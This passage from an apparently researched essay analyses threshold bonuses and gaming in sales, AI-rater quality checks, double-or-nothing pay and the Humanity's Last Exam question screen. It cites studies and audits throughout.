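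Freeman and colleagues compared the three months before the change with the three months after at the firm's largest branch. Life insurance commission rose 38.5% among the newest agents and 53.7% among those in their tenth to twelfth months. It barely changed for agents in months 13 to 18, whom neither scheme covered. Following the same agents over time gave similar results, so the increase did not come mainly from better agents joining and weaker ones leaving.

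Agents gamed the new scheme by putting less effort into other insurance products, which earned no bonus. They also signed up more customers who later withdrew or whom the firm's screening department rejected. Results clustered just above the new thresholds. About 27% of the additional life insurance commission was lost, and lower sales of other products offset about 15% of the rest, leaving roughly 62 of every 100 yuan of additional commission.

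The firm kept about 63% of the total return, after a rough allowance for administrative costs. Monthly turnover among the covered agents also fell by about 2.2 percentage points, which suggests that they found the higher income worth the extra effort.

This is good evidence that gaming need not cancel out the benefits of a threshold scheme. It is weaker evidence that thresholds are better than linear pay, because the firm paid more in bonuses overall and did not test spending the same money on a higher linear commission. Customers pay life insurance premiums for 3 to 20 years, so some badly matched policies may have lapsed long after the three months of the main comparison.

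The firm also had safeguards that the software vendor seems to have lacked. Premiums were standard, so agents couldn't cut prices. The firm normally paid agents only after dealing with withdrawn contracts, so they couldn't make money from fake customers.

### Thresholds that work as goals

A threshold may motivate people even if no bonus comes with it. Kuhn and Yu studied 103 menswear stores in China in 2016, each with a sales team of two to seven people. A store's monthly target was its sales in the same month of the previous year. Reaching it earned each team member a bonus of about $19, or 3.5% of average monthly pay, and raised the commission rate to 1.5 times the basic rate. The commission rate rose to 1.8 times the basic rate at 130% of the target and to twice the basic rate at 160%, but neither increase came with a bonus.

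Kuhn and Yu compared the last day of the month, when a team might have a step within reach, with days when no step was at stake. Teams sold more on average when they could reach one. Results clustered at the target, as expected, but also at the two higher steps, where standard theory predicts a gap. Pay slips labelled the ranges "Standard", "Good", "Excellent" and "Superb", and teams may have valued the label or felt missing it as a loss. The clustering was strongest in larger and more experienced teams, so Kuhn and Yu interpret the steps as shared goals that helped colleagues coordinate.

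Most of the response was probably real selling, because staff had almost no control over prices, tills recorded sales instantly, and customers could not return what they bought.

Behavioural economists had proposed that paying bonuses in advance, and taking them back if workers missed their target, would raise productivity by making the loss feel stronger. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020) randomly varied whether 294 car dealerships received their sales bonuses this way or after meeting the target. The estimates are somewhat imprecise, but they point to substantial harm from prepayment. Pierce and colleagues show that stronger incentives for gaming can produce such harm.

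Effort is often difficult to tell from gaming in sales data. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) designed a laboratory experiment that let them observe false reports directly. They gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds to make words from seven letters. One group was told only to do its best. Another had a goal of nine words per round, which only about one in ten people had reached in a pilot study. A third had the same goal and could keep $2 for each round in which they met it.

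The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported, apparently anonymously, whether they had made nine valid words in each round. In the final round, each student had different letters, so the researchers could match each report to the actual words without learning who had written them.

| Group | Valid words per round | Share of missed rounds reported as met |
| --- | --- | --- |
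| Do your best | 5.46 | 3% |
| Goal only | 5.83 | 8% |
| Goal and $2 | 6.17 | 13% |

Both goal groups made significantly more false reports than the group without a goal. They also produced slightly more words, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that time pressure reduced the usual effect of goals on output.

False reports were especially likely when students had fallen just short of the goal. People in the worked model also game the measure only when the gap is small, but the reason must be different here, because ticking the wrong box takes no more effort for a student with three words than for one with eight. Schweitzer and colleagues argue that a small lie is easier to justify and that narrowly missing a goal is more painful to admit. Honest miscounting would also be most common close to the goal, although students had at least 25 minutes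 to check their answers.

According to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, a later study found that setting high goals one after another can deplete people's self-control and lead to unethical behaviour. The study extends the original finding but does not replicate the near-miss result.

### What applies to paid rating work

Raters, like salespeople, can influence the score that determines their pay, and their scoring periods are often much shorter than a quarter or a year. If every batch has its own threshold, a rater may be close to one several times a week. The mortgage study is probably the best guide to how raters behave near a threshold, because hurried judgements can meet a quota and still be wrong.

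The 6–8% loss at the software vendor does not carry over to rater pay, because raters have no prices to cut and no customers to persuade to sign early. Raters can shift results between batches only if the employer lets them choose which items to take or when to submit them. They could then save easy items for a batch that is close to the threshold.

Benson's findings on staffing depend on long employment and on recruits who take months to become productive. Someone who judges nine pairs of answers on Prolific has no such relationship with the employer. A short job removes some opportunities for gaming, but it also removes the prospect of promotion or dismissal, which might encourage careful work. The findings on quota adjustments could still apply where a team leader has a target to meet and can change the raters' pass mark.

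The insurance firm's success is harder to repeat in rating work. Bad insurance sales were often exposed when a customer withdrew or failed the screening, but nothing similar exposes a careless preference judgement, so the employer has to check for it with golden questions or a second rater before paying the bonus. The false reports in the word experiment are relevant mainly to things that raters report themselves, such as hours worked, because the employer marks the golden questions.

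## Bonuses for raters who pass a quality check

To pay raters for care, a company first has to measure it. A typical bonus scheme has four steps:

1. The company offers base pay for a batch of items, plus a bonus for passing a quality check.
2. The rater labels the batch, ideally without knowing which n items count towards the check.
3. The company scores those n items and applies a test, such as at least 80% correct.
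4. The rater receives the base pay, and the bonus too if the score passes.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) compares this threshold contract with a linear one, which pays in proportion to the share of checked items that pass.

### What a check can detect

In Liu, Wang and colleagues' coin-flip model, η (eta) is the probability that the rater attends to an item. The rater knows η, but the company sees only the labels.

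One way to estimate η is to have an expert label some of the same items. The chance that the rater and the expert agree is

(1 + cη) / 2, where c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½), averaged over the items

Here p is the chance that the rater, when attending, prefers the first answer, and q is the chance that the expert does. If both are 90%, c is 0.64. A fully attentive rater then agrees with the expert 82% of the time, and a rater with η = 0.8 agrees 76% of the time. If both are 60%, the figures are 52% and 51.6%, which are practically impossible to tell apart.

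Many real pairs are close calls like this. For three of the four public datasets they examined, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that an expert would have to check 100 to 500 items per rater, even on very optimistic assumptions. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, the company might as well hire experts to do the labelling, but their work would need checking too.

Their alternative is a repeat-label check, in which n pairs appear twice in the batch and the company looks at whether the rater gives the same answer both times. An attentive rater does so except with some small probability δ, while a coin flip matches half the time. The chance of a match is therefore

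η(1 − δ) + (1 − η)/2

With δ at 2%, a fully attentive rater matches 98% of the time and a rater with η = 0.8 matches 88% of the time. If the company repeats 50 pairs and requires 47 matches, about 98% of fully attentive raters pass, but only 15% of those with η = 0.8. With 50 expert checks on the 90% pairs and a pass mark of 40, roughly 70% of the first group and 30% of the second pass. The repeat-label check also doesn't depend on the rater and expert having the same taste, but it relies heavily on the assumption that careless raters choose at random.

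### Easing off towards the pass mark

If the company could see η, it would pay a fixed sum for the level of care it wanted. Since it can't, pay has to depend on the check, and so partly on luck. Raters who dislike risk want compensation for that. The company's shortfall from the ideal contract is roughly proportional to the variance of the pay.

Under linear pay, luck averages out over the n checks, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Under a threshold, the remaining risk is that a careful rater misses the bonus through bad luck. If the rater's care stayed the same, more checks would make such misses exponentially rarer. But a rater who is almost certain of the bonus can put in less effort with little risk of losing it.

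The earlier worked model, with a bonus of 100 for a score of 80%, shows how much this matters. Suppose a rater would score 70% without trying, and each further percentage point takes effort worth 2.5. The standard deviation of the score is about 8 points with 25 checks, 4 with 100 and 2 with 400. The last column shows what would happen if the rater could choose only between expected scores of 70% and 89.4%.

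| Checks | Expected score the rater chooses | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance of missing it at a fixed 89.4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 89.4% | 12% | 12% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 84.1% | 2.1% | 0.0001% |

The rater adds effort until the value of one more point equals its cost. By the earlier formula, a point is worth 100 × φ(x)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the score and x is the number of standard deviations by which the expected score exceeds the pass mark. Because σ shrinks as 1/√n, φ(x) must shrink at the same rate, so x grows only as √(log n). The chance of missing the bonus is approximately φ(x)/x, so that chance and the company's shortfall both shrink as 1/√(n log n).

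Liu, Wang and colleagues prove this rate for raters who can vary their care continuously. They cite a 2023 proof by Frick and colleagues for workers who have only a few fixed levels of effort, as in the last column. In that case, the shortfall falls exponentially and a threshold does better than linear pay. Continuous effort seems to better describe a rater whose attention drifts over a long batch, but some choices, such as whether to read the answers at all, are closer to all-or-nothing.

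Going from 25 checks to 100 reduces 1/√(n log n) from 0.11 to 0.047 and 1/n from 0.04 to 0.01, so the shortfall falls by a factor of about 2.4 under the threshold and 4 under linear pay. We can't tell from these figures which contract is better at 25 checks, because each rate is multiplied by an unknown constant. In one of their simulations, which used expert checks on a dataset with many close calls, the threshold came closer to the ideal when there were few checks, and linear pay came closer from about 100 checks.

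A threshold also makes the rater's behaviour more predictable. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that it keeps raters near a level the company chooses, which linear pay doesn't guarantee. In the worked example with 100 checks, a rater who needs effort worth 1.25 for each point would aim for 88.2%, and one who needs 5 would aim for 84.7%. The company can therefore set the pass mark without knowing much about how much effort the rater needs. But if each point takes effort worth about 6, the rater gives up on the bonus and stays at 70%.

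### Choosing golden questions

Golden questions check raters against known answers instead of the expert's opinion. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for these questions. Their answers should be certain, because a careful rater and one who answers at random look the same on a question where opinion is evenly split. They should also resemble the other questions, or raters will recognize them and take care only on those.

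These criteria can conflict. If most pairs in a batch are close calls, a pair with an obvious answer stands out. Very clear questions are also better at testing whether raters are paying attention than whether they would check a difficult claim.

To find candidate golden questions cheaply, Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to select the pairs it was most certain about. On most of six datasets, the model agreed with the human label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. They suggest that experts then screen the selected pairs. The method might favour raters who use the same shortcuts as the reward model. For example, if the model has learned to score long answers higher, the longer answer will probably be correct on many of the golden questions it selects.

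Their Prolific experiment compared two ways of presenting the same two golden questions. Half of the 90 raters saw them disguised as ordinary questions, while the other half saw them with an added line that identified them as attention checks and gave the answer to choose. The table shows accuracy on the other seven questions.

| Golden questions | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one |
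| --- | --- | --- |
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Labelled, with the answer given | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated careful raters from careless ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 7. With 45 raters in each half and only seven other questions per rater, this difference could be due to chance. All 90 raters could earn the same bonus, so the experiment does not show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

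Two golden questions are also very few. Someone who flips a coin throughout passes both 25% of the time, and a rater with η = 0.8 passes both 81% of the time. If raters must get all ten of ten questions right, these pass rates fall to 0.1% and 35%. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

### Experiments on the bonus itself

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) provides better evidence on whether bonuses improve work. It reports a series of randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. In the first, 1,000 workers received a base payment of $0.50 to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling errors. Some could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found.

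Workers with this bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than those without one. Workers who got the extra $1 regardless of performance also found 1.3 more, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with $0.97 for workers with the threshold bonus.

Ho and colleagues attribute the improvement from unconditional pay to the risk of rejection. Customers on Mechanical Turk can reject a submission, and the worker then loses the payment and some reputation. Many workers therefore treat a flat payment as a threshold reward with an unknown pass mark, and work harder when there is more to lose. When neither group had a bonus, workers who were sure of the base payment after finding a single error found 1.5 fewer errors than those without this guarantee. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) describes the same incentive on Prolific, where the threat of rejection sets a minimum standard even under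 a fixed wage.

In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues varied the threshold. The $1 bonus raised the number of errors found by 1.1 with a 25% threshold and by 1.2 with a 75% threshold, though the evidence for the 25% threshold was weaker. With a 100% threshold, they found no clear improvement over no bonus, perhaps because some workers gave up.

The wording of the bonus rule mattered more than whether the threshold was 25% or 75%. A bonus for finding "at least 5" errors set almost the same threshold as a bonus for finding 25% of the errors that others found, but workers under the 25% rule found 1.9 more errors. They did not know how many errors there were, so they may have aimed higher to be safe. This suggests that a company can discourage workers from easing off by keeping the pass mark vague, although this could hurt morale, as it does in sales.

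Ho and colleagues also tested bonuses of $0.05, $0.50 and $1 at the 75% threshold. The $0.05 bonus, a tenth of the base pay, made practically no difference. The $0.50 bonus, equal to the base pay, improved the work, and raising it to $1 added little. At least for this task, then, a bonus starts to matter somewhere between a tenth of the base pay and all of it. The Prolific bonus, at half the base pay, falls in that untested range.

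A bonus improved accuracy in spotting differences between images but not in transcribing handwriting or recordings of heavily accented speech. Workers who spent longer did better work in the two tasks where bonuses helped, but time and quality had no clear relationship in the other two. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay before offering a bonus, to see whether workers who spend longer do better work. By that test, bonuses for AI raters would probably suit checking facts or code better than judging matters of taste.

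UCLA Anderson Review's *Trying Out Bonus-Pay Theory on Unsupervised, Low-Skill Tasks* describes a later proofreading experiment by Nur Kaynar and Auyon Siddiq with 500 Mechanical Turk workers. Workers earned base pay for finding 25% of ten errors and a bonus for finding 75%. When base pay was low, raising the bonus from 10 cents to $1 increased the share of workers who earned it from 21% to 36%. When base pay was $1, raising the bonus increased the share only from 34% to 37%. Many workers found no errors, even though this meant missing the base pay.

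### Passing without taking care

Raters can game each kind of check in a different way. Golden questions are expensive to write, so companies reuse them, and each one reaches more raters than an ordinary question does. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) shows that workers can identify golden questions by pooling records of what they have seen.

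They simulated the method on records from a real labelling job. After a warm-up period, workers who answered only the questions flagged as golden could finish in as little as a fifth of the normal time and still stay above the platform's usual pass mark of 70%. On a second, larger dataset, they saved about half the time. The method depends on wide participation, and the saving was negligible if only a tenth of the workers joined.

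When Checco and colleagues gave real workers a tool that flags likely golden questions, the workers spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, so overall quality rose. Workers who know how to game a check may therefore not do so, although they might behave differently outside an experiment. The obvious defence is a larger pool of golden questions. In the researchers' model, when over 16% of the questions were golden and each worker answered 30, the tool recognised fewer than a fifth of the golden questions after a quarter of the work.

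Raters who can follow their score during a batch can also stop trying once the bonus is safe or out of reach. The company can avoid this by hiding the running score, but that removes feedback that helps honest raters improve.

*The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* tested golden questions that workers could recognise, in tasks like marking objects in images. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards maintained quality better than doing either alone, and warnings and bonuses improved it further. The best version adjusted the testing as it went and had several tiers of consequences. Several tiers may help because a worker who has secured one still has something to gain or lose at the next.

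A more basic weakness of repeat-label checks is that a rater can pass them by always choosing the longer answer. This rater's labels would match on 100% of the repeated pairs, compared with 98% for the fully attentive rater in the example above, so they would earn the bonus more reliably than a careful rater. Liu, Wang and colleagues' results do not cover this case, because careless raters in their model choose at random.

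Swapping the order of the answers when a question is repeated would catch a rater who always picks the one on the left, but not one who chooses by length. Golden questions can catch both if the correct answer is often the shorter one and appears equally often on each side. Using both kinds of check works better than using either alone.

### How rating firms pay

Mercor, which supplies raters to AI developers, recommends hourly pay in its customer guide and says many leading AI labs it works with have adopted hourly pay. The guide describes several pay schemes and their drawbacks.

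| Scheme | What it encourages | Drawback, according to Mercor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay per task | Volume and predictable costs | Raters rush, skip harder tasks and do the minimum |
| Hourly pay | Flexibility when instructions change | Raters have no reason to work efficiently |
| Hourly pay plus a bonus per task | Higher volume | Raters may rush unless there is also a quality requirement |
| Hourly pay up to a maximum time per task | Less idle time | Raters avoid complex tasks |
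| Pay per task, adjusted for quality | Careful work | Raters dispute their quality scores |
| Bonus for reaching an hours target | A minimum amount of work each week | Can be less cost-efficient |

These are Mercor's statements about its own business, and it has a financial interest because it takes a fixed percentage of what raters earn. But its reasoning about pay per task makes economic sense. If a rater earns the same for every task, taking extra care only lowers their hourly earnings unless the company checks quality.

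Pay per task often includes a threshold too. According to SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, online platforms pay many crowdworkers per task, and only if the client approves the result. When the client's criteria are unclear, workers don't know what threshold they must meet to be paid, as on Mechanical Turk.

Time limits can create a similar jump in pay. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor on a project for a leading AI lab whose client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Running even a minute over then means losing the pay for that task, and the easiest way to save time is to read less. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a Guardian report about a rater of Google's Gemini models whose time limit was cut from 30 minutes to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate answers of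 around 500 words in that time, and she began to doubt the quality of her work. These are individual accounts, so they show the pressure to hurry but not how much worse the ratings became.

Pay differences between countries lead to another kind of gaming. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports a black market in European accounts on platforms such as Outlier, which pays raters according to local wage levels. A person who buys one of these accounts earns more for the same work. Buying accounts also undermines any quality check done only at the start, since the person who passed the test may not be the one doing the rating.

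The best-documented recent problem is raters who hand their work to a language model. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for this. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* gives further details from Cox's report. One contractor said people did it "all the time". Mercor, which had employed two of the sources, said it immediately removes anyone it catches. Under the projects' guidelines, reviewers should look for signs such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work, and should not use AI detectors because they are considered unreliable. Interviews with a few anonymous contractors can't establish how common the practice is.

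Bonuses based on the checks described above would do little to stop raters from using language models to answer for them. A good model will usually get golden questions right if their answers are obvious, especially if another model selected the questions, and it will often choose the same answer when a pair comes up again. A rater could therefore earn the bonus with little effort by submitting a model's preferences instead of their own.

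Cox also spoke to a contractor who had trained models for several firms and sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. International Business Times quotes the contractor as saying, "I did feel guilty about doing this kind of work at the start". With enough golden questions, this behaviour would be much easier to catch than a rater's use of a language model.

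## Pay that multiplies with each correct answer, and prizes for questions that defeat a model

An employer may want raters to skip the questions they can't answer so that an expert can handle them. But if pay rises with each correct answer and a skip earns nothing, a rater never loses by guessing. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed an accelerating scheme in which raters earn the most by skipping the questions they can't answer.

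### Doubling the bonus or losing it

The employer first chooses T, the level of confidence above which it wants an answer. (Confidence targets for language models, covered later, use the same idea.) The rater then answers or skips each question without knowing which ones are golden. The bonus starts small, and each golden question changes it:

- A correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T.
- A skip leaves it unchanged.
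- A wrong answer reduces it to zero for the whole batch.

In Shah and Zhou's example, T is 1/2, the batch contains three golden questions and the top bonus is 80 cents. The starting bonus is therefore 80 × (1/2)³, or 10 cents.

| Result on the three golden questions | Bonus |
| --- | --- |
| All skipped | 10 cents |
| 1 correct, 2 skipped | 20 cents |
| 2 correct, 1 skipped | 40 cents |
| All correct | 80 cents |
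| Any wrong | 0 |

Suppose a rater would earn a bonus of B by skipping a question, and thinks their best answer has probability p of being right. Answering earns 2B with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of 2pB. That is more than B whenever p is above 1/2, however large B already is. For other values of T, answering earns an average of pB/T, so the rater should answer when p is above T. Any question could be golden, so the same reasoning applies to every question.

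On a question with two options, the rater's best guess is always at least 50% likely to be right, so raters have no reason to skip when T = 1/2. An employer who wants raters to skip close comparisons needs a higher T. With T = 3/4, each correct answer raises the bonus by a third.

Shah and Zhou also designed a version with several levels of confidence. In one of their tasks, a correct answer marked "absolutely sure" raised the bonus by 50%, and a wrong one reduced it to zero. A correct answer marked "moderately sure" raised the bonus by 40%, and a wrong one halved it. With these numbers, "moderately sure" pays better on average than skipping when a worker is more than about 56% confident, and "absolutely sure" pays best above about 83%.

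### Why one mistake costs the whole bonus

A simpler, additive scheme also rewards honest skipping. With the same top bonus, the employer could add 26.7 cents for each correct answer to a golden question, 13.3 cents for each skip and nothing for an error. But someone who picks at random between two options, or skips everything, would earn 40 cents on average, compared with 10 cents under double or nothing. With ten golden questions and the same top bonus, they would still average 40 cents under the additive scheme, but less than a tenth of a cent under double or nothing.

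Shah and Zhou require that a rater who attempts some golden questions and gets them all wrong receive the minimum pay, which they call the no-free-lunch condition. This condition alone would allow a bonus for one correct answer and nine wrong ones, but they prove that double or nothing is the only scheme that satisfies it and always makes honest skipping the best choice.

Two golden questions are enough to see why. A rater whose confidence is exactly T should be indifferent between answering and skipping, so for each question

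T × (bonus if right) + (1 − T) × (bonus if wrong) = bonus if skipped

This equation must hold whatever happens on the other question. Suppose the rater gets the first question wrong and skips the second. The no-free-lunch condition then sets the bonus on the right-hand side to zero. Bonuses can't be negative, so both bonuses on the left must also be zero, and the rater gets no bonus even if the second answer is correct. If there are no errors, the "bonus if wrong" term disappears, and a correct answer has to pay 1/T times as much as a skip.

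An employer might also want to pay nothing to a rater who skips every question. Shah and Zhou prove that no scheme can do this and still reward honest skipping, because a rater who is unsure of every question would rather guess than skip and be sure of earning nothing.

Careful raters can easily lose the bonus under this scheme. Someone who answers everything and is right 95% of the time has an 86% chance of keeping it with three golden questions, 60% with ten and only 8% with fifty. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, and with that many, such a rater would usually lose the bonus.

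### Nine tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tested their schemes in 2013 on nine tasks, such as recognising the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs, reading number plates and transcribing speech. In each task, 35 workers had no skip option and earned a fixed amount per correct golden answer, 35 could skip under double or nothing, and 35 used the version with confidence levels. There were 945 worker-task pairs in total.

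In one task, workers identified the breeds of dogs in 85 photographs, seven of which were golden questions. Workers without the skip option earned 8 cents for each golden question they answered correctly, up to 56 cents. Under double or nothing, the bonus started at 0.78 cents and could reach about a dollar. Everyone also received 5 cents for taking part.

Among the questions that workers attempted, the error rate was much lower under both new schemes than under the ordinary one. The total cost was similar, and in most tasks somewhat lower. Because skipping leaves fewer answers, Shah and Zhou also took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers in the five multiple-choice tasks. Double or nothing produced fewer errors in most of these comparisons and at least halved them in many.

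These results favour combining a skip option with multiplying pay, but they don't show how much each contributed. No group could skip under additive pay, so the skip option may explain much of the improvement. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and would not expect workers to fully understand a scheme after a few tasks worth a few cents. They expect incentives to matter more when workers have had time to learn how to game a scheme.

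### When its assumptions fail

The calculation above assumes that raters care only about average pay. Suppose a rater instead values a bonus by its square root, so that 80 cents feels only twice as good as 20. This rater should answer only when at least 71% sure, and will skip questions that the employer wanted answered. Shah and Zhou show that the employer can correct for this with a steeper schedule, here 1.25, 5, 20 and 80 cents, but would have to know each rater's attitude to risk. Shah and Zhou consider risk neutrality reasonable because workers do tens to hundreds of small tasks a day, so luck averages out. This argument is weaker for a rater whose bonus depends on one long batch.

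As with an ordinary bonus, raters must also not be able to recognise the golden questions. Under double or nothing, the gain from learning the answer to one golden question depends on how the rater does on the others. A rater who would otherwise skip that question gains 10 cents if they skip the other two golden questions, but 40 cents if they get both right. Under the additive scheme, the gain is always 13.3 cents. Under double or nothing, pooling records to find golden questions, as in the simulations by Checco and colleagues, would therefore be most profitable for raters who already do well.

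Raters can also gain by colluding, either by sharing golden answers or by copying whoever is most confident. They gain nothing by agreeing on answers they think are wrong, because each bonus depends only on the rater's own answers. If three independent raters are each right 80% of the time on a two-option question, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but this falls to 80% if two of them copy the third. The employer then mistakes the copied answers for independent confirmation.

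Shah and Zhou also assume that a rater's chances of being right on different questions are independent. Suppose the instructions have four equally likely readings, each giving a different answer to every question. Any single answer is 25% likely to be right, so the employer would want the rater to skip. But a rater who applies one reading throughout has a 25% chance of getting all three golden questions right. Under the multiplicative scheme, that gamble is worth 20 cents on average, while skipping all three earns 10. Under the additive scheme, the same gamble is worth 20 cents and skipping earns 40. Multiplying pay therefore rewards the same correlated gambles that help raters who are below a threshold.

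Finally, raters need to know how sure they are. In simulations, Shah and Zhou added random error to workers' confidence, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and skipping still improved the labels. They did not simulate workers who are consistently overconfident. A rater who feels 60% sure but is right only 40% of the time will answer when T is 1/2, which lowers the quality of the data and the rater's pay.

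Even when the scheme works, the skipped questions are mostly the hard ones. Shah and Zhou suggest sending them to experts or to more raters. If the employer drops them, the remaining data will make the job look easier than it is.

### Prizes for questions that models get wrong

AI developers also pay people to write questions, and a question commonly counts as successful if a language model gets it wrong. Models were scoring above 90% on popular benchmarks, the question sets used to measure what models can do, so researchers wanted harder ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and graduates. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised it.

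The organisers awarded $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, from a prize pool of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, with authors listed by how many of their questions were accepted. The rewards therefore jumped at three points, which were acceptance, a place in the top 550 and a place in the top 50.

Before submitting a question, a contributor had to test it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. All the models had to fail a question that asked for an exact answer, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since that might be luck. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through to human reviewers with graduate degrees. Most questions received one to three reviews, and organisers or trained experts then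 chose the final set.

Some questions passed the screen by luck. One of the screening models, o1, later answered 8% of the final set correctly. The allowance for multiple-choice questions may explain part of this, but Phan and colleagues also note that a model can answer the same question differently each time.

### How a wrong official answer passes the screen

The screen compares each model's answer with the contributor's official answer. If the official answer is wrong, the screen counts a model's correct answer as a failure. A question with a wrong official answer is therefore much more likely to pass the screen than a sound one.

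For illustration, suppose 5% of submissions have a wrong official answer. Suppose also that 15% of sound questions defeat the models, while 95% of questions with a wrong official answer do. (The other 5% fail the screen because a model makes the same mistake as the contributor.)

| Out of 1,000 submissions | Official answer right | Official answer wrong | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted | 950 | 50 | 5% |
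| Defeat the models | about 142 | about 48 | 25% |
| Defeat stronger models, which fail on only 5% of sound questions | about 48 | about 48 | 50% |

The share of errors rises from 5% to 25%, although nobody in the example has cheated. About 19% of submissions pass, roughly the same share as in Humanity's Last Exam, but the other figures are assumptions. The last row suggests that this kind of screen gets worse as models improve, because it removes more of the sound questions and hardly any of the faulty ones.

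Human review could catch these errors, but Phan and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After releasing the benchmark, the organisers offered rewards for reporting errors until March 2025, and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full. According to an April update on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the organisers removed every error that participants had correctly reported, along with questions that a web search could easily answer.

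### What the audits found

In July 2025, after those corrections, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse examined the 321 text-only questions in these subjects with independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at about 29% and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions.

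The audit measured how often published research conflicts with the official answers in two subjects. It can't give an error rate for the other questions, most of which are in different fields. A conflict also doesn't always mean the contributor made a mistake, because they may know of newer or unpublished results.

Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and let the original contributors respond to objections. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. The figure rose to 25% when Phan and colleagues counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, based on a sample of 200 questions, with a plausible range of roughly 10% to 20% from sampling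 error alone.

The organisers also argue that reviewers can miss an obscure but decisive paper, that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are fair reasons not to treat every disagreement as an error, though the last can apply only to the 24% of questions that are multiple-choice. Even on the organisers' own figures, nearly one in six official answers is in dispute, which matters a great deal when the best models' scores are close. The organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update with corrections and new questions.

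*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review done for the Chinese company Alibaba, covered all 2,500 questions. The reviewers accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A revision could be to the question, the official answer or the explanation, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Some questions are in the uncertain group because their subject is hard to judge objectively, not because anyone found a mistake.

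Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark. On items where the original question or answer was faulty, the gain was 30 to 40 points. One would expect this if the original marking had often counted correct answers as failures. But the evidence isn't fully independent, because Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers to find errors and suggest corrections, although experts made the final decisions.

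### Whether the prizes caused the errors

Ríos links the high error rate to the rule for selecting questions. The calculation above makes this plausible, but the explanation doesn't depend on the prizes, since the same screen would have let through a large share of faulty questions even if every contributor had received a flat fee.

Prizes could make this worse. A contributor might write more questions instead of checking the answers to existing ones. If a question defeats all the models but one, its writer might also make the wording slightly ambiguous until the last model fails, much as people in the worked model game the measure by exactly enough to close the gap. This would be hard to distinguish from honest revision, because the organisers encouraged contributors to change a question, for example by adding options, if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

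But the prizes also gave contributors a reason to be careful, because the organisers chose the winners and defeating the models was not enough to earn money. Each question also carried its contributor's name and institution, unless the contributor chose to remain anonymous. None of the audits compared these questions with others written for flat pay, so we can't tell from them whether the prizes raised or lowered the error rate. A direct test would offer prizes to a random half of the contributors and a flat fee to the rest, put all their questions through the same screen, and compare the error rates.

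Whatever effect the prizes have, the organisers could remedy the flaw in the screen by paying only for questions that defeat the models and whose official answers match those of an independent expert. Suppose the expert agrees with 85% of the sound answers and 5% of the wrong ones. In the example with 1,000 submissions, about 121 sound questions and 2 faulty ones would then pass, which lowers the share of errors from 25% to 2%.

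This second condition takes expert time and loses 15% of the sound questions. The lost questions would probably include many of the hardest, such as those based on a contributor's own experiments that few others can answer. Contributors who know the rule would also have less reason to submit such questions.

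## What training algorithms do with a pass/fail reward

A pass/fail reward has only two values, so it has no curvature of its own. Squaring a linear score from 0 to 100 makes it an accelerating reward, but squaring a pass/fail reward changes nothing because 0 and 1 are their own squares. The training algorithm can still add curvature. Each prompt has a probability p that the model's answer passes, and algorithms differ in how they weight prompts with different values of p.

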